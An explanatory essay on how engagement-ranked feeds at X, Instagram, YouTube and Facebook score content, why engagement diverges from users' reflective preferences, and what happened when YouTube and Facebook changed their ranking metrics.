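# Why engagement-ranked feeds diverge from what users want, and what happens when simple fixes are tried

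## How a feed is ranked and what engagement measures

A recommender system is software that picks items for each person from a collection far too large to look through. Amazon used the first widely known one to suggest products in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed with films in 2000. Social media platforms adopted the technique in the 2010s and now use it to decide which posts and videos each user sees, and in what order. The result is the feed, the list people scroll through when they open Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X. Earlier social feeds were mostly chronological, showing posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first.

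That arrangement became hard to keep as the number of posts grew. By 2016, Instagram users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, according to a company figure cited in Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Platforms need some rule for choosing which posts people see, and nearly every large platform came to show first the posts each user is most likely to engage with.

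Engagement here means measured user behaviour on a platform, such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares. A platform can record this behaviour as it happens, but it has no comparable record of whether users were later glad to have spent their time that way. Much of the dispute over feeds is about how far engagement can serve as a measure of that later judgment.

### From candidates to a screenful of posts

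X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its main feed, called For You, so its version is the easiest to follow. The system first gathers candidate posts from two main sources, which X (2026) describes in the documentation for its May release. One is a store of recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other is a search of posts from everybody else. One neural network condenses the user's history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for every post, and the search returns the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Narayanan explains that this step can be crude because it doesn't have to order the posts, and because no platform will keep a user waiting for a better selection. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, read the older 2025 release and found that it gathered about 1,700 candidates each time a user opened the feed. Filters then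 remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and, in the 2025 code, anything more than 48 hours old.

A larger model then predicts what the user would do with each remaining candidate post. X's current model estimates a probability for each of fifteen actions. Eleven include liking, replying to, reposting, clicking or lingering on the post. The other four show displeasure: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

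All these predictions are based on past behaviour. Narayanan summarises the method as looking at how similar users engaged with similar posts, where "similar" mostly means that the same people engaged with the same things. The data has to be corrected for distortions. For instance, people pay more attention to posts near the top of a feed, so a click on the first post may show less interest than a click on the sixth. Even after such corrections, the predictions are rough. Narayanan put the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1% on most platforms in 2023, and at a little over 5% on TikTok.

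The system then turns the predictions into a single number, the ranking score:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The platform multiplies the probability of each action by a weight it has chosen, then adds up the results. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while mutes and reports have negative ones. X uses this formula, and *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives essentially the same one for Instagram Feed, though the live version also multiplies some groups of terms. This seems to be the usual approach. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop with staff from seven major platforms, describes the core of a ranking algorithm as typically a weighted sum of engagement predictions, though the full algorithm often has hundreds of further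 terms and adjustments.

After scoring posts, X lowers the scores of repeated authors, because a user who often likes one friend's posts would otherwise get a feed full of them. It also adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. Bekavac and Mayer found that the default settings in the 2025 code multiplied a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer did not follow the author and by 0.75 again if the post was a reply, so a reply from an account the viewer did not follow kept 56% of its original score. X can override those defaults on the live site. Finally, the system filters out deleted posts, spam and gore, and adds advertisements and other modules.

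### A worked example

Suppose a feed has room for one more post, and there are two candidates. Post A is a friend's photo. Post B is a provocative post that makes people want to reply. To keep the calculation short, only likes and replies count toward each post's score.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, both weights 1 | Score, replies weighted 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (friend's photo) | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
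| Post B (provocation) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.65 |

With both weights at 1, the photo ranks first, 0.21 to 0.11. With the reply weight raised to 10, the provocation ranks first, 0.65 to 0.30. The user and the model's predictions about her are the same in both columns, and only the reply weight differs. The two posts tie at 0.23 when the reply weight is 3, and the provocation ranks first at any higher weight.

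Negative weights can reverse the ranking again. If there is also a 0.02 chance that the user mutes B's author, and muting has a weight of −20, B's score drops by 0.40 to 0.25 and the photo again ranks above it.

The weights matter a great deal, and outsiders mostly do not know them. The code X released in 2025 contains 30 ranking weights, but Bekavac and Mayer found every one set to a placeholder of zero, with the real values held elsewhere. When X published the rewritten system in January 2026, PPC Land noted in *X's algorithm source code drops* that the documentation again gave no values. The few published numbers suggest that a reply weight of 10 is not far-fetched. According to documentation from 2023, Twitter counted a reply as 27 likes, and Facebook at one point counted a reshare as 30.

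### How platforms choose the weights

Platforms find out by experiment how much a reply is worth, because no theory predicts it. In an A/B test, they assign users at random to the old version of the feed or a new one, wait, and compare the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than random noise must come from the change. Instagram runs these tests more or less continuously. Chen and colleagues, engineers at its parent company Meta, describe tuning the weights with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses the results so far to choose which settings to try next. The tuning aims to improve a few "north-star" metrics, which are company-level measures of success.

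Instagram predicts how likely a viewer is to share a post outside the app. In one experiment, the engineers added this prediction to the score as two terms, the plain probability and a second term that takes into account whether the probability is above the viewer's usual rate of sharing. They compared four versions of the feed over one week, each on 3% of traffic. With both terms in the score, outside shares were 59% higher than with neither, and sessions (separate visits to the app) were 0.088% higher.

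Part of that gap arises because few people share posts outside the app, so a modest number of extra shares is a large percentage increase. The rest arises because putting an action into the score is very effective at increasing that action but much less effective at bringing people back. Chen and colleagues prefer to measure sessions for roughly this reason, because each session is a new decision to return and reordering posts can't easily inflate the number. They add that even a small relative gain in sessions is worth having at Instagram's scale. They also report a change that went live even though it cut time spent in the feed by 0.118%, because it improved a measure of users' interest in posts from accounts they do not follow.

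The claim that platforms maximise engagement can mean several things, because Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can pursue a metric. At the lowest level, predicted clicks and likes are part of the score used to rank posts. At the second, teams use metrics to decide whether to launch a change, usually after a test of one or two weeks. At the third, teams have goals for six to twelve months, and they measure progress by comparing users with a group who never received the new features. The highest level consists of the company's aims, such as increasing daily active users and revenue. The people running a feed can rank it by predicted engagement while caring mainly about these company aims.

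Platforms run the slower checks because short tests can mislead. Narayanan recounts that Facebook found that sending people more notifications raised engagement at first and lowered it over a year. But a platform makes too many changes to test each one for a year, so it releases most of them after a week or two of testing.

### Why engagement

Even if the company's real aims are revenue and people coming back, it can't use them directly to decide which post to show. Nobody can measure how showing one person one photo changes her chance of still using the app next spring. But the app immediately records whether she tapped "like" on the photo, and it does the same for every other post in her feed.

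Narayanan calculates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds, and skips half of what comes up gives TikTok more than half a million recorded reactions. Ratings and survey answers are scarce by comparison. YouTube's engineers gave this in 2016 as their reason for training their model on what people watched instead of on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or surveys.

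The less technical reason platforms rank by engagement is money. Most large platforms depend on advertising, and engaged users see more of it. The Indian Express, reporting on a proposed Australian law on feeds, said engagement appeals to platforms because they can measure it, it makes users more likely to return, and it brings in advertising revenue.

Some evidence supports the claim about returning. At a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues, several platforms reported that they had kept groups of users on a roughly chronological feed for long periods. Those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it, and the difference lasted for months or years. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of engagement predictions, because the ordinary feed included much else and the chronological feed usually had some quality filters of its own.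 Still, for a company choosing between the two, the result favors the ordinary feed.

Engagement also carries information about what people like. Someone who watches every woodworking video to the end and skips every football clip is showing the platform their actual tastes. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) starts from this point and then describes its limits. People also reply to a post because it made them angry, or click on it to find out what it is about. A like is better evidence than a click that a person values a post. The workshop participants had similarly noticed that effortful acts, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tended to matter more for retention than quick ones.

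Some apparent interest in a post is only habit. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between a viewer's predicted chance of liking a post and how often that viewer likes posts in general. A high prediction may mean that the post is good, or that the viewer likes nearly every post.

### Three kinds of preference

Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its makers want. What it stands in for needs careful definition, because "what the user wants" can mean at least three things.

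A woman buys a bag of crisps at the station every evening. Her revealed preference, what her choices are taken to show about what she wants, is for crisps. When a researcher asks what she would like the kiosk to stock, she says fruit. That is her stated preference, what she says she wants when asked, and she may say so partly because of how the answer sounds. If she thought it over, knowing what the crisps cost her in a year and how she feels after eating them, she might decide that she wants them only on Fridays and would rather eat dinner earlier on the other days. That is her reflective preference, what she would endorse after calm, informed thought.

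Her purchases at the kiosk showed that she enjoys crisps, and her survey answers showed that she does not want them every night, but either source alone would have given a wrong picture of her preferences. Behaviour and survey answers are both imperfect measures of reflective preference, which nobody can observe directly.

A feed ranked by engagement relies on records of what users do. Narayanan gives the example of a person who lingers on an angry video, enjoys it in the moment and regrets it later. The system records the lingering, but unless the platform asks about the regret, it either goes unrecorded or affects the data too late and too weakly for anyone to connect it to the video.

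An imperfect proxy can still be useful as long as it roughly tracks the goal. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link to the goal once someone makes it a target. Suppose a platform notices that posts with many replies usually have good conversations under them, so it raises the weight on replies to 10. The feed now favours any post that draws replies, for whatever reason, including post B in the table above. Some authors notice and begin to end every post with a question. Replies go up, and a high reply count becomes weaker evidence of a good conversation. Goodhart's law doesn't predict how fast or how far the link will weaken, which depends on the measure and on how hard people try to raise it.

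## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to satisfaction

YouTube has changed the goal of its recommendations several times, and its own staff have written about most of the changes. Cristos Goodrow, the company's vice-president of engineering, wrote in a September 2021 post on YouTube's blog that in 2008 the site ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone the same "Trending" page, which few people used. Most viewing at the time came from searches and from links people shared elsewhere. YouTube then built personal recommendations, which appear on the homepage and in the "Up Next" list beside a playing video. By 2021 they accounted for more viewing than either searches or channel subscriptions.

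### Clicks

YouTube's early recommendations favoured videos that people clicked on. Goodrow gives the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights of Wimbledon in 2011. She clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail suggest footage of the match, but it shows someone in a bedroom talking about it. The next video she tries is another fan talking. By the time she finds the footage, she has clicked on several videos she didn't want, and the system has counted each click in that video's favour.

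People click on a video before seeing any of it, so a click reflects only what the title and thumbnail led them to expect. Creators of clickbait, videos with exaggerated titles, gained views and lost nothing when people left after ten seconds. Eric Meyerson, then YouTube's head of creator marketing communications, admitted the problem in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a post YouTube published in August 2012. He wrote that the old system had favoured videos that attracted clicks over videos that kept people watching, and gave the example of thumbnails showing cleavage.

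### Watch time

YouTube changed its suggested videos in March 2012 to favour those that people went on watching. Later that year it began to rank search results in the same way, as Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* reported. YouTube's engineers described a later version of the system in a 2016 paper. The blogger hardikp (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)*, gives its target as expected watch time per impression, an impression being one showing of a video to one person:

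expected watch time = chance of a click × average minutes watched after a click

Some invented numbers for the tennis fan show what this does to the ranking.

| | Chance of a click | Minutes watched after a click | Expected minutes per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan in a bedroom, misleading thumbnail | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Ten-minute highlights | 0.06 | 8 | 0.48 |
| Two-hour recording of the match | 0.03 | 25 | 0.75 |

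The video of the fan in his bedroom ranks first by clicks. Switching to expected watch time moves it to last place by a wide margin, which is the fix YouTube wanted.

Thumbnails still matter under the new rule, because a picture that doubles the chance of a click also doubles the expected watch time if the extra viewers stay as long as the others. But the rule removes most of the reward for attracting people who leave at once. In September 2012, after months of testing how custom thumbnails affected watch time, YouTube let more of its partners choose their own.

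Views dropped by 20% as soon as watch time entered the recommendations, according to Goodrow. This is roughly what we would expect if people no longer had to click through several wrong videos to reach the right one. Sources disagree about total viewing time. Meyerson wrote that it rose immediately and kept rising. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that it had fallen along with the views, even though the average time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. Softpedia seems to have inferred the fall from the view counts, while YouTube had the actual data. A temporary dip is still possible, though. After a 20% drop in views, the average time per video has to rise by 25% to keep the total level, and Softpedia's figures show a rise of 17%, although they may not cover the same months.

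Any dip was short. Meyerson put viewing at over 4 billion hours a month in 2012. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) cites a YouTube figure from 2017 of a billion hours a day, more than seven times as much. This is consistent with YouTube's claim, in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, of 50% growth a year since the change. It is unclear how much of the growth came from the new measure, because much else about YouTube changed in those years.

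### What watch time got wrong

The bottom row of the table shows a new problem. A long video can get more watch time than a short one simply because it is longer. The two-hour recording beats the highlights even though half as many people choose it and the average viewer watches less than half of the match.

Creators noticed that length might matter, but they disagreed about the direction. Meyerson had heard from some who were cutting their videos shorter, hoping that viewers would finish a larger share of each one, and from others who were padding them out to gain minutes. He told both groups that it wouldn't reliably work. The system, he explained, favoured videos that contributed to a longer session on YouTube, including whatever the viewer watched next, so a short video that led on to others could do well and a comedy sketch that dragged could do badly. (A later section takes up formal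 models of creators who adapt to a metric.)

Counting the whole session addresses the complaint about padding, but it further penalizes videos that quickly give viewers what they need. Suppose a man with a dripping tap finds a two-minute video that shows him which washer to replace, then closes YouTube to fix the tap. He got what he came for, but the video would score poorly on the session measure. A rambling twenty-minute version that left him unsure and sent him to three more videos would have scored better.

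YouTube later allowed for differences between viewers. In 2021, Goodrow told creators that some people are satisfied after watching only small parts of videos, so the system may use minutes watched for one person and the share of the video watched for another (Tubefilter, 2021). This doesn't help the man with the tap, though it may help with people who like to skip around.

Watch time also counts minutes that viewers later regret, and doesn't distinguish them from the rest. In 2012, Meyerson wrote that more viewing was a signal that viewers were happier with what they found. In 2021, Goodrow wrote that not all watch time is equal, and said he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. He gives no estimate of how much viewing is like this.

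### Asking viewers

YouTube responded by surveying viewers. It asks them to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, then asks why they gave it a high or low rating. YouTube counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A viewer who watches a 10-minute video she rates five stars and a 30-minute video she rates three has 40 minutes of watch time but 10 minutes of valued watchtime.

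People don't fill in a survey for most of the videos they watch, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it does receive to predict how everyone else would have answered. Engineers check the model by comparing its predictions with real answers that were left out of the training data.

This check can reveal bad predictions for people who answer surveys, but not for people who never answer, because their ratings aren't in the data. Suppose half of a video's viewers are fans who would give it five stars and half are indifferent and would give it two. If 10% of the fans and 1% of the others answer the survey, 91% of the answers are five stars, although only half the viewers would give that rating. A model that can't tell the two groups apart learns to give every viewer about a 91% chance of rating the video five stars. The held-back answers are skewed the same way, so the prediction looks accurate.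 If the model can recognise fans, for instance from their viewing history, it can correct much of the error. It can't correct for differences between people who answer and people who don't if the viewing history doesn't show them. Goodrow does not say what share of viewers respond or how YouTube selects them.

Even when everyone responds, the ratings are limited because each covers only one video. A person can honestly give four stars to each of twelve videos and still wish she had gone to bed after the third. People may also give a lecture an extra star because they would like to have enjoyed that kind of video, much as the woman at the kiosk said she wanted fruit.

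YouTube kept its older measures when it added surveys. In its official explanation of its recommendations, as archived in January 2022, it still listed clicks and watch time, and said that longer watch time suggests that the viewer found a video more valuable. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019), a paper by Google researchers, presents a ranking model with several competing objectives. Elfrink (2019), in *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video*, identifies the platform as YouTube and sorts the objectives into engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes and dismissals. As on X, the model combines its predictions into one score.

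The engineers use several behaviours because, they say, no single one reflects a video's true usefulness to the viewer (passage reproduced in Wikibase Personal data's *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*). That is sensible, but somebody still has to decide how many extra minutes of viewing make up for a lower chance of a like.

### Overruling the viewer

Some of YouTube's repairs put the company's own judgment above both viewers' behaviour and their stated preferences. Goodrow points out that people may report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube still doesn't want to recommend those videos.

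YouTube had been restricting recommendations on a smaller scale for years. In 2011 it stopped recommending videos that its software classified as racy or violent. In 2015, three years after the switch to watch time, it noticed sensational tabloid videos on people's homepages and began to demote them. In 2019 it extended the approach to "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking YouTube's rules but doesn't break them. Goodrow's examples are videos saying that the moon landing was faked or that orange juice can cure cancer.

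Human evaluators follow published guidelines to judge, for example, whether a video is inaccurate, deceptive, intolerant or potentially harmful. YouTube combines their answers into a score and trains a model to imitate them, because no team of people could rate every upload. The model scores all videos on the site, and the recommender demotes those the model classifies as borderline. People can still find these videos by searching or by subscribing to the channel. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell call this method "values engineering", in which people label examples according to some value and engineers build a classifier from the labels. They found that it had worked on a variety of problems, but that companies took up the problems one at a time and seldom involved users.

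YouTube reports that the 2019 change cut US watch time by 70% for borderline videos that it recommended from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. Total viewing of borderline videos may have fallen much less. The figure also relies on YouTube's own classifier, so a conspiracy video that the classifier misses is neither demoted nor counted. According to a YouTube information sheet, viewing of recommended borderline videos fell in other countries too. By 2021 the company said its goal was to keep views of borderline videos that came from recommendations below 0.5% of all views.

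Goodrow writes that when YouTube demoted tabloid-type videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on them. This complicates the idea that YouTube was giving up engagement for the sake of responsibility, since the ranking system had been promoting those videos to increase watch time. Perhaps they kept people watching for an evening but made them less likely to come back. Goodrow doesn't say how YouTube ran the comparison, so the result is at most a hint that some of the harm came from measuring over too short a period.

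### Did the recommendations radicalise people?

The best-known criticism of watch time is that it led YouTube to recommend increasingly extreme videos, because outrage keeps people watching. Fortune reported in April 2019 that YouTube was working on new measures of quality, after critics blamed watch time for rewarding outlandish and offensive videos. The company declined to discuss the new measures or say whether it had abandoned watch time.

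In 2021, the non-profit foundation Mozilla published a widely quoted finding from volunteers it had asked to report videos that disturbed them. YouTube's algorithm had recommended 71% of the reported videos, according to *YouTube's algorithm pushes hateful content and misinformation* (Goujard, 2021). They included conspiracy theories about 9/11 and the coronavirus, and videos promoting white supremacy. YouTube was therefore recommending such material well after the 2019 change. But the 71% figure alone doesn't show that recommendations were worse than other routes to a video. According to Brookings, around 70% of all YouTube views come from recommendations, so if disturbing videos were spread evenly over everything people watched, about 70% of them would have been recommended too.

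Goodrow denies that the recommendations drive people to extremes. He cites independent papers which concluded that they don't, and that people's political viewing on YouTube reflects tastes also seen in the rest of their browsing. He adds that YouTube has no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average, and that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than round-earth ones. The argument about averages is weak because a personalised system recommends flat-earth videos to the few people who will watch them for hours, not to average viewers. Goodrow himself says that a very small portion of viewers find borderline content satisfying.

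Independent evidence is harder to dismiss. In August 2022, Liu and colleagues created 140 simulated users, each with its own Google account, and had each one watch 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, militant atheism, the American political left or the American political right. For accounts that watched alt-right videos, the alt-right share of the top ten homepage recommendations rose from 2% to 20%. For the other topics, the matching share rose to between 28% and 37%. On average, no topic ever filled more than half the recommendations, so Liu and colleagues avoid the phrase "filter bubble".

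They also checked whether YouTube was only recommending channels the account had already watched. For the political left, nearly all the homepage recommendations on the topic came from channels new to the account. The share was lowest for the alt-right, the topic that worried critics most. New channels supplied about a quarter of the homepage recommendations on that topic and none of those in the list beside the videos.

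The experiment did not test whether videos become more extreme step by step, and the simulated users had no feelings or curiosity that a video could influence. It also took place three years after YouTube began demoting borderline content, so good results from 2022 don't show that the 2016 system was harmless. Without a matching experiment from before 2019, nobody can say how much of the result is due to the new policy. The evidence does count against the stronger claim that YouTube was routinely leading ordinary viewers to fringe content in 2022. All of these findings are compatible with a small group having seen a lot of extreme material, some of it recommended by YouTube.

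### Do the buttons work?

Viewers can also tell YouTube directly what they don't want by pressing "dislike", choosing "not interested" or "don't recommend channel", or deleting a video from their watch history. In 2022 Mozilla tested all four methods with volunteers who had installed its browser extension, RegretsReporter.

According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. For five of them, it added a "Stop Recommending" button to the videos YouTube offered. In four of those groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of the four kinds of feedback, while in the control group it did nothing. The sixth group had no extra button, so that Mozilla could see whether an easier control made people give more feedback. The study ran from December 2021 to June 2022 with 22,722 participants, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video.

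Mozilla called a recommendation bad if it was similar to a video the same person had already rejected. Research assistants at the University of Exeter compared 44,434 pairs of videos, and a machine-learning model judged the rest of the 163 million. Tubefilter (2022) reported that among the high-risk pairs the assistants judged, 39% of recommendations in the control group were bad. "Don't recommend channel" reduced this to 22%, deleting the video from the watch history to 28%, and "dislike" and "not interested" only to 35%. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the results as the share of bad recommendations prevented, which was 43% for "don't recommend channel", 29% for deleting from the watch history, 12% for "dislike" and 11% for "not interested".

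One volunteer's history included a video about what happened to the bones of a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week. The volunteer deleted it, but over the next three months YouTube kept recommending videos from the same genre, in which someone's organ fails after they drink a lava lamp or eat gas station sushi. About two months in, it recommended the cookie dough video again.

YouTube replied that the study misunderstood the buttons. In a statement that 9to5Google printed, the company said the controls do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. YouTube spokesperson Elena Hernandez said viewers can block a particular video or channel, according to infoDOCKET's *YouTube’s ‘Dislike’ Button Doesn’t Do What You Think* (2022).

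This criticism is partly right. Mozilla counted every similar video as a failure, but it concedes that one press of a button perhaps shouldn't suppress a subject permanently, and that what people watch afterwards may justify bringing it back. The high-risk pairs also weren't a random sample, so 39% is not the rate at which ordinary users encounter such videos. But these points don't explain the differences between the groups, because Mozilla judged all of them by the same standard. Avoiding echo chambers is also a poor reason to keep showing gun videos to someone who has asked to see fewer of them.

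Liu and colleagues tested the same controls on their simulated users and ranked them in nearly the opposite order. After the 40 videos, each account tried 40 times to get rid of its topic, using a single method. The table compares their results with Mozilla's and gives the share of American adult YouTube users who knew that each control existed, which Liu and colleagues estimated from a survey of 300 people.

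| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Change in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) | Users aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | −49% | 35% |
| Delete from watch history | 29% | −77% | 51% |
| Dislike (a video already watched) | 12% | −45% | 94% |
| Not interested | 11% | −88% | 56% |

The most likely reason the studies disagree is that their users behaved differently. Mozilla's volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each, and they went on using YouTube as they liked. The simulated users repeatedly refreshed the homepage, pressed the button whenever the topic appeared, and watched nothing else. Pressing "not interested" persistently can apparently clear a topic from the homepage, but a few presses among hours of ordinary viewing have little effect. "Don't recommend channel" worked as its name suggests in both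 studies. In the simulation it removed the chosen channels almost completely, but other channels on the same topic took their place.

Even persistence had no significant effect on the list beside a playing video. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues always checked that list next to the same video on the unwanted topic. They ran only five accounts for each combination of topic and method, so the exact percentages are uncertain. They also warn that YouTube may have changed its pages since 2022.

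The survey also found that many users don't know about the controls or don't use them. Nearly everyone knew about "Dislike", but only 38% of those who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations had used it to get rid of them. "Not interested", the most effective control in the simulation, was unknown to 44% of users, though 83% of those who knew about it and had needed it had used it. Becca Ricks, who co-wrote Mozilla's report, argued in Engadget's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ barely works, according to new study on recommendations* that platforms rely on observing what people do when they could ask them what they want. YouTube does ask, through surveys and these buttons, but it can learn the tastes of viewers who never open the menu only from what they watch.

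## Facebook: rewarding comments and reactions to promote meaningful interaction

YouTube kept watch time and tried to correct it. In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would instead focus less on how long people stayed and more on whether they interacted with each other. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told his product teams to change their goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions". Facebook then used Meaningful Social Interactions, or MSI, as the name of an internal metric.

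Zuckerberg said the change was meant to improve people's well-being, citing research that passively consuming media, particularly video, was not as good for them as interacting with others. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, said Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher. Zuckerberg warned that time on the site and some measures of engagement would fall. Fortune (2018) reported that, by the end of the month, changes to the feed had cut time spent by roughly 5%. But comments, reactions and reshares are also forms of engagement, so Facebook was replacing one proxy for user welfare with another that it hoped would be more accurate.

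Most of what outsiders know about MSI comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former member of Facebook's civic integrity team, disclosed in 2021. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues count more than 1,300 of them in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Does Facebook reward outrage?*, Zuckerberg replied that critics were using leaked documents selectively to paint a false picture of the company. Selectivity is a reasonable concern with any leak, and these documents also mix test results with outsiders' complaints and employees' opinions.

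The documents show a second motive for the change. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. They never established why the numbers fell, though they came to suspect that video and other professional content was crowding out posts by ordinary people. Both motives favoured more conversation and less video.

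### Thirty points for a comment

Facebook gave itself little more than a month to decide how many points each kind of interaction was worth. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note from December 2017 that sets out the points for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad", "angry"), or reshare without added text | 5 |
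| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give the same points except for event replies. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five "tokens", which are roughly words. Facebook could then multiply the points by a figure for how close the two people were, which was 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers.

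These numbers came partly from a survey that asked over 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. The rest came from experiments in which Facebook gave some people's posts a few more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many additional posts those people would write. Facebook was short of original posts, so it had reason to measure what keeps authors posting, but the experiments didn't measure what readers gain.

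The table also fit the survey results rather poorly. People said that whom they interacted with mattered more to them than the type of interaction. Yet a long comment was worth thirty times as much as a like, while an interaction with a stranger was reportedly discounted by only 70%. Many users also cared little whether others reshared their posts, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends, but a reshare with a few words attached got the maximum 30 points.

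Facebook added up the points after a test to measure how much "meaningful" interaction a new version of the feed had produced. It also ranked the feed to encourage as many points as possible. In the ranking formula given earlier, the points act roughly as the weights on the predicted actions. A 2% chance that a user will write a long comment then adds 0.6 to a post's score, the same as a 60% chance that she will like it. The full calculation was far more complicated. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) mentions more than 10,000 signals that could feed into the predictions.

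A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that MSI wasn't a "sea change", since the ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. She also said the company had tested three strengths of MSI on some users before launch. Even if both statements are true, the change could still have been large, because new weights alone can reverse the order of two posts.

### From an argument to the top of the feed

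The point system ignored what comments said. "What a lovely photo of you" and "You people are ruining this country" each have six words, so each would earn 30 points between friends, but the second is more likely to get a reply. If two strangers quarrel under a post and each writes ten long comments, they produce 20 × 30 × 0.3 = 180 points, as many as 180 full-value likes from friends. The system learns from such threads to predict more comments on similar posts, and shows those posts to more people. Publishers who track their own engagement can then work out which kinds of posts to publish.

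In November 2018 a Facebook researcher measured part of this chain by looking at posts linking to BuzzFeed, and found that those with more negative comments got more clicks on the link. The same was true for 13 other popular publishers and domains. This is only a correlation, and a provocative headline might attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking. Either way, publishers were getting more traffic from posts that upset people. The researcher predicted that some publishers would pursue this traffic at the expense of their audience's well-being, which was a reasonable inference but wasn't tested in the analysis.

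Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, said it was already happening. He emailed Facebook that autumn about a BuzzFeed post listing things that almost all white people are guilty of saying. The post drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while the company's articles on self-care and animals struggled to get attention. His staff felt pressure, he wrote, "to make bad content or underperform". Peretti had a commercial interest in complaining, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. Not all divisive publishers benefited from the change, either. Traffic to Breitbart, the right-wing news site, fell by 46% over the same period.

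Political parties made the same complaint. Two Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80% because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and described themselves as "trapped in an inescapable cycle of negative campaigning". Parties in Taiwan and India told the researchers similar things. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions towards what did well on Facebook.

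Politicians have an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for their own behaviour, and the Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own posts. But parties seldom volunteer that they have become nastier, and these complaints came from several countries with different politics. Figures from outside the company are inconclusive. Constella Intelligence, a risk protection firm, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% in 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have raised tempers anyway.

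By autumn 2018, engagement with the pages of local Republican parties in the US had risen significantly on Facebook but not on Twitter, according to researchers cited in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. They thought the ranking change might have doubled the shares of local Republican posts relative to Democratic ones. (Republican officials had met Facebook executives that June to complain about the changes.) National events are a less likely explanation, since their effect would probably have shown up on Twitter too. But Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said they could not identify the cause without access to the algorithm, and a rise in shares doesn't show that the posts had become angrier.

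*Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a Facebook memo to staff from October 2021, contains the company's main defence. It argues that polarization in the US began rising decades before social media, that it has fallen in some countries where social media use is high, and that a ranking change on one platform can't explain it. These are good arguments against the claim that Facebook is the main cause of political division, but they don't address the parties' narrower complaint about what they had started to post. The memo also concedes that the change made people more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" or an old classmate with extreme views.

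### Why the metric survived

MSI did well on the measures Facebook watched most closely. A research note from November 2019 found that during 2018 MSI had increased social interactions, daily users, revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds. But Hagey and Horwitz, citing tests from August 2018, say that time on Facebook fell. Both could be right if people spent more time on their feeds and less elsewhere on the platform, but the published accounts don't show whether they did.

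But when Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in summer 2018, many felt that the quality of their feeds had gone down. People did find posts shared by close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, which supported the original idea. Staff concluded that the harm from the weight on comments and reshares had outweighed this benefit. This was their judgment, and no single test could have measured the balance.

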